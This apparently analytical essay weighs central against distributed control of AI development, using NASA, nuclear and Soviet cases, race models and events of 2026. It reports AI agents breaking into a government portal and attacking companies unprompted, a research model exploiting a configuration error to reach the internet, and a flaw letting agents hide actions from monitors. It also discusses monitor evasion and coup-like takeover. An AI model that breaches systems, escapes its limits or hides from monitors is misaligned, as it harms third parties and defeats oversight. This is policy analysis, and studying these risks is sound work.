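NASA ran all American human space flight when it lost the shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. A rubber seal in a booster rocket joint failed, hot gas escaped, and all seven people on board died. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had discussed problems with the seals for years. The night before the launch, they warned that cold weather could cause a disaster, but company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected a delay.

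The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger disaster for President Reagan, found that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to accommodate NASA, a major customer. It judged that the officials who approved the launch would probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts. It recommended that NASA set up a safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of the programmes it checked.

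The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Safety staff at the field centres still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Government auditors criticised this in 1990, and in 1999 an assessment team again found that the safety organisation was not independent enough.

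On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch and made a hole that let in hot gas. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers assessing the strike wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers decided the pictures were unnecessary before anyone had finished the analysis. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that practices from the time of the Challenger accident "had returned to NASA", including schedule pressure and safety staff who stayed silent.

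This is the best-known case of an organisational failure that came back after reform. It is weaker evidence under the recurrence test than it looks, because NASA never fully carried out the most important reform. It does show that a central agency can formally accept a limit on itself and avoid it in practice for 17 years.

The shuttle's flight record is ambiguous too. NASA lost 1 of its first 25 shuttle missions, then flew 87 safely before losing Columbia. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have been only about 3 percent. If the risk was 2 in 113 throughout, the chance was about 21 percent. So the changes after Challenger may have made the shuttle safer, or NASA may have been unlucky in 1986.

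Another explanation is money and deadlines. The shuttle programme lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in the decade before the Columbia accident, and NASA was under pressure to deliver parts of the International Space Station on time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who largely wrote the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, uses the term "structural secrecy" for when information fails to pass between layers of an organisation. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* reports her warning that accidents tend to recur while economic strain and schedule pressure last. Any large company can have many layers and a tight schedule, so neither is unique to central control. Thiokol's wish to please its main customer is closer to what critics have in mind, because a supplier with many buyers risks less by disappointing any one of them.

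The board also compared NASA with the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and has no stake in cost or schedule. Launches it checked failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. The rockets and their makers' experience may have differed, so this is only rough evidence that an outside checker without a deadline can do more for safety than competition between launch companies.

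### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a legal duty both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. In 1957 it published an estimate that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. Its experts updated the study for larger reactors in the mid-1960s and estimated up to 45,000 deaths, but the commission did not release the update until 1973. At public hearings in 1972, some of its own specialists doubted that the emergency cooling systems it had approved would work. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to another agency.

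The unpublished study is good evidence that an agency that promotes a technology will withhold bad news about it. But the AEC was split partly because, after the 1973 oil embargo, the government wanted one agency for research on every kind of energy. That would have been a reason to reorganise the AEC even if it had regulated well.

The events that followed make the split a useful test of dividing control. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions. The company still had not done so in March 1979, when a valve stuck open on another of its reactors, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

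The plants' owners, their supplier and the regulator were separate organisations, and the warning still got lost between them. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, also found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude survived in the new regulator. Dividing control therefore did not cure the problem within five years, though it may have helped afterwards. The commission published its criticism within seven months of the accident, and the power companies then set up an institute to share reports of operating problems.

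### Chernobyl

The Soviet government owned, designed and regulated its nuclear power plants. Operators normally stop a reactor by inserting rods that absorb neutrons, which slows the chain reaction. In the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the start of an emergency shutdown could briefly raise the power there and make the emergency worse.

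In 1983, Soviet engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that inserting an RBMK reactor's control rods could briefly increase its power under some conditions. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised changes, but he did not make them, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised analysis by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that people widely believed the dangerous conditions would never occur, and "apparently the matter was forgotten". A 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant had pointed to related weaknesses, but Chernobyl's operators did not know what had happened there or why.

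On 26 April 1986, operators testing a reactor at Chernobyl triggered a shutdown while almost all its control rods were fully raised. The rods' faulty design probably contributed decisively to the power surge that destroyed the reactor. The advisers still faulted the operators, who had changed the test plan on the spot when they could not reach the intended power. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, later disputed parts of the advisers' technical account in NEI Magazine.

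Fear of reporting explains only part of this. The news from Ignalina reached the designer, who had the authority to act, so the main failures were that he did not act and that nobody made him. The IAEA advisers blamed a regulator that was not independent and could not resist pressure for production. They also thought an independent technical review would surely have found the design faults.

The Soviet government was no more open after the accident. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, its experts blamed the operators and left out the flaw in the rods. Some foreign analysts could not reproduce the reported surge from the causes they had been given, so they looked for another and appear to have been the first to suggest the rods in public. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. When a new Soviet inquiry began in 1990, its chairman was warned that it could have serious political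 consequences, he told NEI Magazine. Skilled foreigners with no access to the plant had discovered something the Soviet state had kept from them. Critics of a worldwide AI monopoly fear losing this kind of outside scrutiny.

The engineering flaw was easier to remove. The Soviet authorities told the IAEA's advisers that they had replaced the rods, cut full insertion time from 18 seconds to 12, and added a faster emergency system. They did this without giving up central control, though only after a catastrophe. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, so nobody can say whether its old habits would have returned.

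### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, the programme behind the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, is the defenders' best example. One organisation has controlled the design, construction, operation and disposal of the Navy's reactors since the first nuclear submarine. By 2003 the fleet had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. (The Navy lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, but the board did not count either as a reactor accident.)

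The programme seeks out bad news. Its leaders ask for minority opinions, and when nobody disagrees with a proposal, they expect management to criticise it thoroughly. They receive reports by several routes. The director serves for at least eight years, long enough to live with the results of a bad decision. Between 1996 and 2003 the programme taught more than 5,000 of its people about the causes of the Challenger accident, while NASA had no comparable training based on its own disasters.

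The US Navy has had no reactor accidents in 5,500 reactor-years, but this does not prove that the risk is negligible. At 95 percent confidence, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,800 a year for each reactor. The Soviet navy also ran its reactors centrally, and it had fatal reactor accidents on the submarines K-19 in 1961, K-27 in 1968 and K-431 in 1985. The contrast suggests that management matters a great deal under central control, although the two navies also had different reactor designs and resources.

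Other things may explain the American success. The programme had no product to sell, and it improved a familiar type of reactor over decades, while AI developers train a new and more capable kind of system every few months. It also held authority over technical safety separately from the commanders who operated the ships, so power within the Navy was already divided. The board thought this separation crucial and recommended something similar for NASA.

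| Test | NASA | Atomic Energy Commission | Chernobyl | Naval Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Critic, weakly: old practices returned after a partial reform | Neither: Congress abolished it | Neither: no thorough reform before 1986 | Defender: decades without a reactor accident |
| Management | Defender, weakly: better-run Navy programmes did better | Neither: no comparable body | Neither: a badly run system failed | Defender: the Soviet navy did much worse |
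| Degree | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Division | Not tried | Defender, weakly: a warning got lost after the split | Not tried | Unclear: safety authority was already separate |
| Mechanism | Critic, partly: a supplier gave way to its main customer | Critic: the promoter withheld its own study | Critic, partly: no independent regulator | Defender: leaders sought out dissent |
| Cost | Critic: schedules outweighed caution | Critic: it withheld a damaging estimate | Critic: a known flaw stayed in place | Neither: little public record of costly choices |

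Naval Reactors shows that a central programme can keep its leaders informed. The other three cases make it likely that such a programme will fail to do so unless someone with separate authority insists on hearing bad news. None of the four allows a clean comparison between more and less concentrated control, and Three Mile Island is a reason not to assume that several organisations would have done better.

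### OpenAI and the Australian portal

An incident in 2026 shows how slowly bad news can travel even when several AI companies compete. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The Australian Computer Society's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* bases its timeline on government emails and text messages.

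OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using a public address for security tips. The agency's staff found the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

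News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, another 29 before it told the agency, and 9 more within the government. OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That explains some delay, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later. On 16 September it published six other reports of misbehaving models and left this one out. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that OpenAI puts incidents affecting third parties on a slower track, for security reasons.

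OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, so the delay matters mainly as a sign of how a developer handles embarrassing news. Competition did not speed up the disclosure. Nobody at Services Australia had noticed the break-in, whereas Hugging Face had found the intrusion into its own systems that July. A legal reporting deadline might have helped, and it could apply whether there is one developer or many.

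Putting the government in charge would not guarantee openness either. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later made the breach public and criticised OpenAI for taking too long. The internal messages came out in November because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. Unlike the agency's own staff, she did not answer to the minister whose department was involved, so she was an outside check. If the government had also owned the AI developer, ministers would have had more to lose from publishing the messages.

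### Employees who speak up

Employees can warn the public about a danger when their employer does not. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger admitted the company did not yet have a plan.

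*Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received his company shares. Giving up the shares is evidence that he is sincere, but not that his forecasts are accurate. In posts quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he claims that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the bad news had already reached the people in charge, but the public had not heard it clearly.

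Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signatories of a July letter asking for the option of slowing AI development, according to Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους*. Better reporting lines would do little to help leaders who already know about a danger but feel unable to act on it alone. Coxon thought that Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but that no company could build superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a joint slowdown. On this view, the problem was race pressure, which a single worldwide project might remove.

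Competition gives dissenters somewhere else to work. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. A single national project would remove that option, and if its work were classified, describing it in public could be a crime. Competing companies can also stop their staff from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back shares from departing employees who refused to promise never to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report, which suggests they were an implementation flaw, at least while journalists could find and publish them.

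Resignations are also an unreliable way to learn about problems. Coxon offered a judgement about the industry and did not reveal a hidden defect in a particular model, so his case provides little evidence about whether staff would expose one. In the Indian Express, Sharma and Monalisa argue that the public should not have to rely on employees to learn that something is going wrong inside an AI company. Regular inspections would be more dependable, but employees know things an inspector might not think to ask about.

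### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems take over most AI research, fewer people will know enough to raise an alarm. Suppose 1,000 employees know about a danger and each has a 0.5 percent chance of telling the public. The chance that at least one does so is more than 99 percent (1 − 0.995^1000). With 50 employees it falls to 22 percent, and with 10 to about 5 percent. The number of people who know still matters in practice, although their decisions are not independent. A threat of prosecution can silence everyone at once, and one resignation can encourage others to speak.

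Automation may make it easier for the head of a project to learn about problems. Software agents leave detailed records, and OpenAI found the Australian break-in by searching them nearly two months after the event. Employees may hide bad news to protect their careers. A monitoring system that reads every record would not have that reason to hide it, so it could free the head from part of the dictator's dilemma. The system might still fail if developers trained it to give answers they liked, or if the agents learned to disguise what they were doing. The head could find some of these faults by planting problems to test whether the system reports them.

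Outsiders could not use the same records if the project's head refused to share them. Automation could therefore help a central project catch its own honest mistakes while making abuse by its leaders harder to expose. Competing companies would also lose human witnesses if they automated their research, so that loss is a shared-cause failure. But with several companies, there would still be some skilled people outside any one of them, like the foreign analysts who looked for another cause after Chernobyl.

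## The failures of distributed control

When several developers compete, no one company employs all the skilled people, but each company has rivals to beat. Supporters of central control consider this race pressure a built-in defect of distributed control. They think that either the yearly risk of catastrophe under distributed control, r(D, q), is too high at any feasible quality of practice q, or rivalry gradually erodes good practice.

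### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first AI matters. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

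A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The enmity e is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by being reckless.

Suppose two teams have e and µ both equal to 1, and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. (A developer can know its budget without knowing how hard the problem is.) If both are completely safe, either can gain by lowering its safety level by 0.01. This raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. The extra danger matters only in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it reduces the expected payoff by 0.005. The same is true for its rival, so both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain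 and the loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, although both teams would have done better by staying safe.

In general, teams without information choose a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With five teams, the level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. Each team now wins only a fifth of the time, so it loses less by making its own victory dangerous, but it gains as much as before by reducing safety.

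Disaster is more likely when teams know about their rivals. If everyone can see everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and it takes only the precautions its lead allows. Its safety level is the capability gap between it and the runner-up, divided by e. When µ = 1, that gap averages one third for two teams and one sixth for five. The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1.

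| Whose capability a team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Frontier developers in 2026 are closest to the last row, because they sell their models and outsiders score those models. But the race model covers only knowledge of capabilities. If rivals could also check one another's precautions, they might agree to take more. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make such agreements harder to reach.

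Adding teams can reduce the danger. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only the weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough, so a team with no rivals would never cause a disaster. The model leaves out a single controller's mistakes and abuses of power, as well as the technical difficulty of AI safety. If even the most careful project had a 30 percent chance of disaster because nobody fully understood the technology, the risk in the example without information would be 30 percent for one team, 65 percent for two and 86 percent for five. Competition would still increase the risk, but by less. The model also assumes a single winner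 and leaves out laws, customers and lawsuits. It gives good reason to think that rivalry reduces caution, but it can't show by how much.

### The least careful developer

In the race model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk, but several developers may have dangerous systems at once, and any of them might cause a catastrophe that the others could not stop. This risk comes on top of the risk from many independent release decisions, because a developer can lose control of a system it never releases.

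Suppose, with invented numbers, that four developers each have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 20 percent chance. The total yearly risk is about 23 percent. It would fall only to about 22 percent if the four careful developers halved their risk, but to about 14 percent if the careless one did. Careful developers can therefore do little about the total unless they can influence the careless one.

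They might influence it by example. Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, expect competition to produce safer systems where customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. Anthropic had this kind of "race to the top" in mind when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and a pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have done so. They also note that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks.

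However, publishing a framework is easier for a company than pausing development. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each company would put itself at a disadvantage by doing alone what all should do together. If one company stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

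This is direct evidence under the mechanism test, because a developer named its rivals as the reason for weakening a safeguard. But the old pledge had never been unconditional. From October 2024, a clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent ones. Anthropic also gave reasons that have little to do with rivals. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and a RAND report had called the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A single controller with the same policy would have the same incentive.

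Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and said it would still delay its most powerful future models if it had a clear lead, or if every serious competitor could make a strong case that its own models were safe. In the first case, it would stop delaying once it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The leader in the last row of the table behaves similarly, since its caution depends on its lead.

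The effect of a lone pledge depends on the number of rivals. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider binding pledges, but the effect can be calculated from their assumptions. Suppose some teams must keep their safety level at 0.9, the rest choose freely, e and µ are both 1, and no team knows its own or any other team's capability. The chance of disaster is then as follows.

| Teams that must keep safety at 0.9 | Two teams in the race | Five teams in the race |
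|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% |
| One | 20% | 75% |
| All but one | 20% | 29% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

With two teams, one pledge helps a lot. The other team can take fewer risks and still win, so it settles on a safety level of about 0.75. The team that made the pledge wins only 36 percent of the time instead of 50, but it still does better overall because disaster is much less likely. With five teams, one pledge helps little because the other four keep racing one another.

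Anthropic has several close rivals, so it is probably right that a lone pledge would not slow the others much. These figures don't support its stronger claim, that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, because the risk falls in every case. That claim depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier, for example through its safety research. This is hard for outsiders to judge, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer.

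### Wide access as a defence

Other supporters of distributed control accept that some developers will be careless, but argue that society can cope if enough people have capable AI of their own. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should make society better able to withstand misuse and accidents. They thought restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would create single points of failure.

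The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam holds a similar view. *Two AI futures to choose from* contrasts a "Singleton" world, whose safety depends on one system and the people who built it, with a "Plural" world, whose safety comes from almost everyone having powerful AI. In *Plural AI*, a November 2026 interview, Naam compares AI to the printing press and the internet rather than to nuclear weapons. He expects software defenders to have the advantage in the long run, but thinks break-ins will get worse first because attackers adopt new tools sooner. He points out that many attackers already use closed commercial models by getting around their safeguards, so keeping weights secret would not stop them.

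Hugging Face's experience in July supports him, since its investigators needed an open model when the closed ones refused to help. The argument about single points of failure is also sound, but it applies to some harms more than others. Suppose each model has a 10 percent chance each year of a flaw that exposes everyone who relies on it. If the whole world relies on one model, there is a 10 percent chance that everyone is exposed. If people are split equally among five models with independent flaws, the chance that at least one group is exposed rises to 41 percent, but the chance that everyone is exposed falls to 1 in 100,000. In both cases, an average of 10 percent of people are exposed each year.

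That is a good exchange if people can recover from a partial failure. Companies can fix a software flaw and distribute the fix worldwide in days. It is a bad exchange if any single failure harms everybody, as it would if somebody used one of the five models to start a pandemic. Vaccines take far longer to make and distribute than software updates, so success in defending computers is weak evidence that people could defend against biological weapons.

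Naam would also like developers to use one another's AI systems to check their own. This would work best if the systems had different weaknesses, but Cotra (2026) warns in *Could a company overpower nations?* that developers will probably train them all in broadly similar ways. If the AI systems that run the American and Chinese armed forces both had dangerous goals, they might cooperate against the two governments even though their goals differed. No such case has occurred, but the fault common to four companies' cybersecurity tests shows that rivals can share a weakness without knowing it.

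Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself "could pose a material extinction risk". Barnett and Scher already believe it could, so their disagreement with him is mainly about how dangerous one system can become. The break-ins of 2026 do little to settle it. Models attacked real companies without any malicious user telling them to, and Naam's comparison with the printing press would not lead anyone to expect that. But the attacks came nowhere close to threatening humanity.

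### The pauses of 2026

If race pressure were irresistible, no leading developer would have stopped training voluntarily in 2026. OpenAI did so twice.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI at first stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, while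 some smaller experiments were still on hold.

OpenAI's second reason for slowing down was that it suspected a coming model, Astra, could find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and exploit them without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

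In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Anthropic had stopped all its cybersecurity tests in July, and it also paused some training during these months. OpenAI shelved a planned release.

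These pauses are good evidence that a company with close rivals can stop for a while. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, and estimated that its new monitoring needs about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. But the pauses were short. Frontier scores on Epoch AI's index rise by about 15 points a year, so a complete stop of two weeks would set a developer back about 0.6 points, much less than the uncertainty in the leaders' scores. A six-month stop would set it back more than 7 points, enough to drop a leader behind its main competitors. OpenAI's willingness to accept a small setback is little evidence of what it would do if a pause put it that far behind.

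The pauses also came after the models had escaped, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. The September incident was a second escape and came after a reform, but the reform may not have been complete, because OpenAI was still moving work into its more secure systems in mid-August. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Haste may have contributed to these weaknesses, but a monopoly with complicated computer systems could have them too.

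People inside the companies asked for measures that their employers could not take alone. In July, employees of several AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for the option of slowing development. In September, Dario Amodei called for coordination in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Shapira notes in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* that Amodei attached a caveat about China and a demand for chip controls, and links to a report by the news site Rest of World that China rejected the call.

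The race model would predict these appeals, since each team in it would prefer that everyone were more careful. They are also easy to make. A company near the front might welcome an agreement that kept slower rivals from catching up, and asking for coordination makes a company look responsible whether or not anyone agrees to it. The letter is somewhat better evidence than the essay, because ordinary employees who sign it risk annoying their managers. Amodei's and Pachocki's signatures reduce that risk at their companies.

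### Rules that leave several developers in place

Race pressure would be an implementation flaw of distributed control if regulation could remove it while keeping the developers separate, as it can in the race model. A rule that kept every team's safety level at 0.9 would lower the risk to 10 percent with either two teams or five, because no team could gain by taking fewer precautions. Such a rule would set a minimum level of precaution but let each company decide what to train. A rule that required official permission for every training run would centralise that decision.

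Competition and strict safety rules can exist side by side. Airlines compete fiercely on price under common rules and have very few fatal accidents. But rivalry can also weaken a regulator. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft for well over a year. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing had been under great pressure to keep up with Airbus, and that the Federal Aviation Administration had left too much of the safety approval to Boeing's own employees. By the definitions used here, the aviation rules are a feasible practice that people have sustained for decades, with a serious lapse.

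AI regulators would have a harder job than aviation inspectors, who know roughly what a safe aircraft looks like. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a future model is dangerous or which precautions will be enough. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is adequate. Williams and Freund reply that if only strong regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. In February, Anthropic complained that the American government had acted slowly and prioritised competitiveness.

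Forethought considers it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing between Western companies, but says this judgement could be wrong because good regulation is hard in such a young field. The race among American companies therefore looks more like a flaw in how distributed control has been implemented than one inherent to it, though nobody has fixed it yet.

The race with China is different, because American rules don't bind Chinese developers. In the model, a rule that covers four of five teams still reduces the risk of disaster from 80 to 29 percent. The fifth team becomes more careful because its rivals are slower, but it wins a little over half the time. A government that feared a Chinese victory more than an accident would reject such a rule, even though the rule would prevent most disasters. Merging the American companies would not solve this problem, since a national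 project would face the same rival. International rivalry is therefore an argument for an agreement between states or an international project, not for a national one.

### Whether several developers would remain

A defender of central control can also object that competition among several developers may not last. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made this argument in June 2026.

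She notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years. She expects AI to take over AI research and speed it up enormously, as each generation of systems helps build a better one. A few months' lead would then be worth far more than it is now. She thinks there is a good chance that the leading company's systems would become so much better that neither human institutions nor any other AI could defend against them. Police and armed forces would depend on that company for protection, even against the company itself. The company could then exploit AI systems loyal to its chief executive or its exclusive access to the best systems, both of which Davidson and his co-authors count among the conditions for a coup. It could also develop its own weapons.

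Suppose the leader is three months ahead, and research becomes ten times faster once a company's AI can do most of it. By the time the second company reaches that point, the leader will have made progress that would have taken two and a half years at the old pace. If research only doubles in speed, the figure is six months. Today's best open models are about that far behind the leaders, and few people consider that gap decisive. Cotra says that her conclusion depends heavily on the size of the speed-up.

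Even a tenfold speed-up would leave the second company only three calendar months behind, because it would then speed up too. To keep power, the leader would have to do something in those three months that its rivals could not undo, such as seizing their data centres or persuading the government to close them. The gap could also widen if the speed-up continued to grow or the leader bought up most of the available chips.

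The evidence so far does not support Cotra's prediction. The lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands repeatedly since early 2024, and nobody can point to a sustained doubling in the pace of AI research that was caused by AI. The index might miss such a doubling if companies kept their best systems private. More importantly, her prediction is about what would happen after AI takes over most of the research, and all this evidence comes from before then. It shows that today's leads are not decisive, but it is only weak evidence that later leads won't be.

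Anthropic's policy includes a useful marker for when this might start to change. It sets a danger threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. A three-month lead would then equal only six months of progress at the earlier rate, so there could still be time to act. But Anthropic would have to measure the speed-up correctly and publish the result, and the pace would have to stay near double for long enough to pass a law.

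Governments could try to keep the companies at about the same level. Forethought suggests that, besides forcing the leading company to share its weights, they could require it to accept outside oversight of how it trains and uses its models and to sell cheap access to models close to its best. Forethought thinks these measures could make a decisive lead very unlikely if governments carried them out well, though the leader would still be hugely powerful. Cotra is more doubtful, because keeping companies level would be difficult to do precisely and a tighter race would leave each of them less time to make its systems safe. She prefers rules about access and about whom the AI obeys.

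The race model contains the same conflict. Close rivals restrain one another's power but take fewer precautions. A developer with a long lead can be careful, but nobody restrains it. Faster research would make the conflict worse. At ten times the present pace, a developer would lose as much progress in a two-week pause as it does in a twenty-week pause now, and a company that stopped as OpenAI did in August might not catch up again.

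If Cotra is right about the speed-up, distributed control has a built-in tendency to erode, which is a defect, because competition would leave one company in charge. That company would have won by being fastest, and nobody would have chosen its leaders for the job or designed limits on their power. A government deciding whether to centralise would then have to compare a planned single project with an unplanned private monopoly, and several arguments against a single controller would apply to both.

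## Control by one government in 2026

No government has yet owned its country's only frontier developer. The closest thing to a test is the US government's use of its existing powers over several competing companies in 2026. It tried to dictate how its armed forces could use one company's model, forced that company to withdraw two of its newest models, and then asked the industry to accept auditors. This falls far short of a single project, or of the nationalisation that Ackerman wants. Officials did not choose which systems to train or take possession of any weights, and customers who lost one company's model could switch to another's. Of the five points of control, the government briefly controlled release and contested control of use.

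### Anthropic and the Defense Department

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law.

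The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used Claude.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, because together they implied that Anthropic was both too dangerous to use and indispensable to the country.

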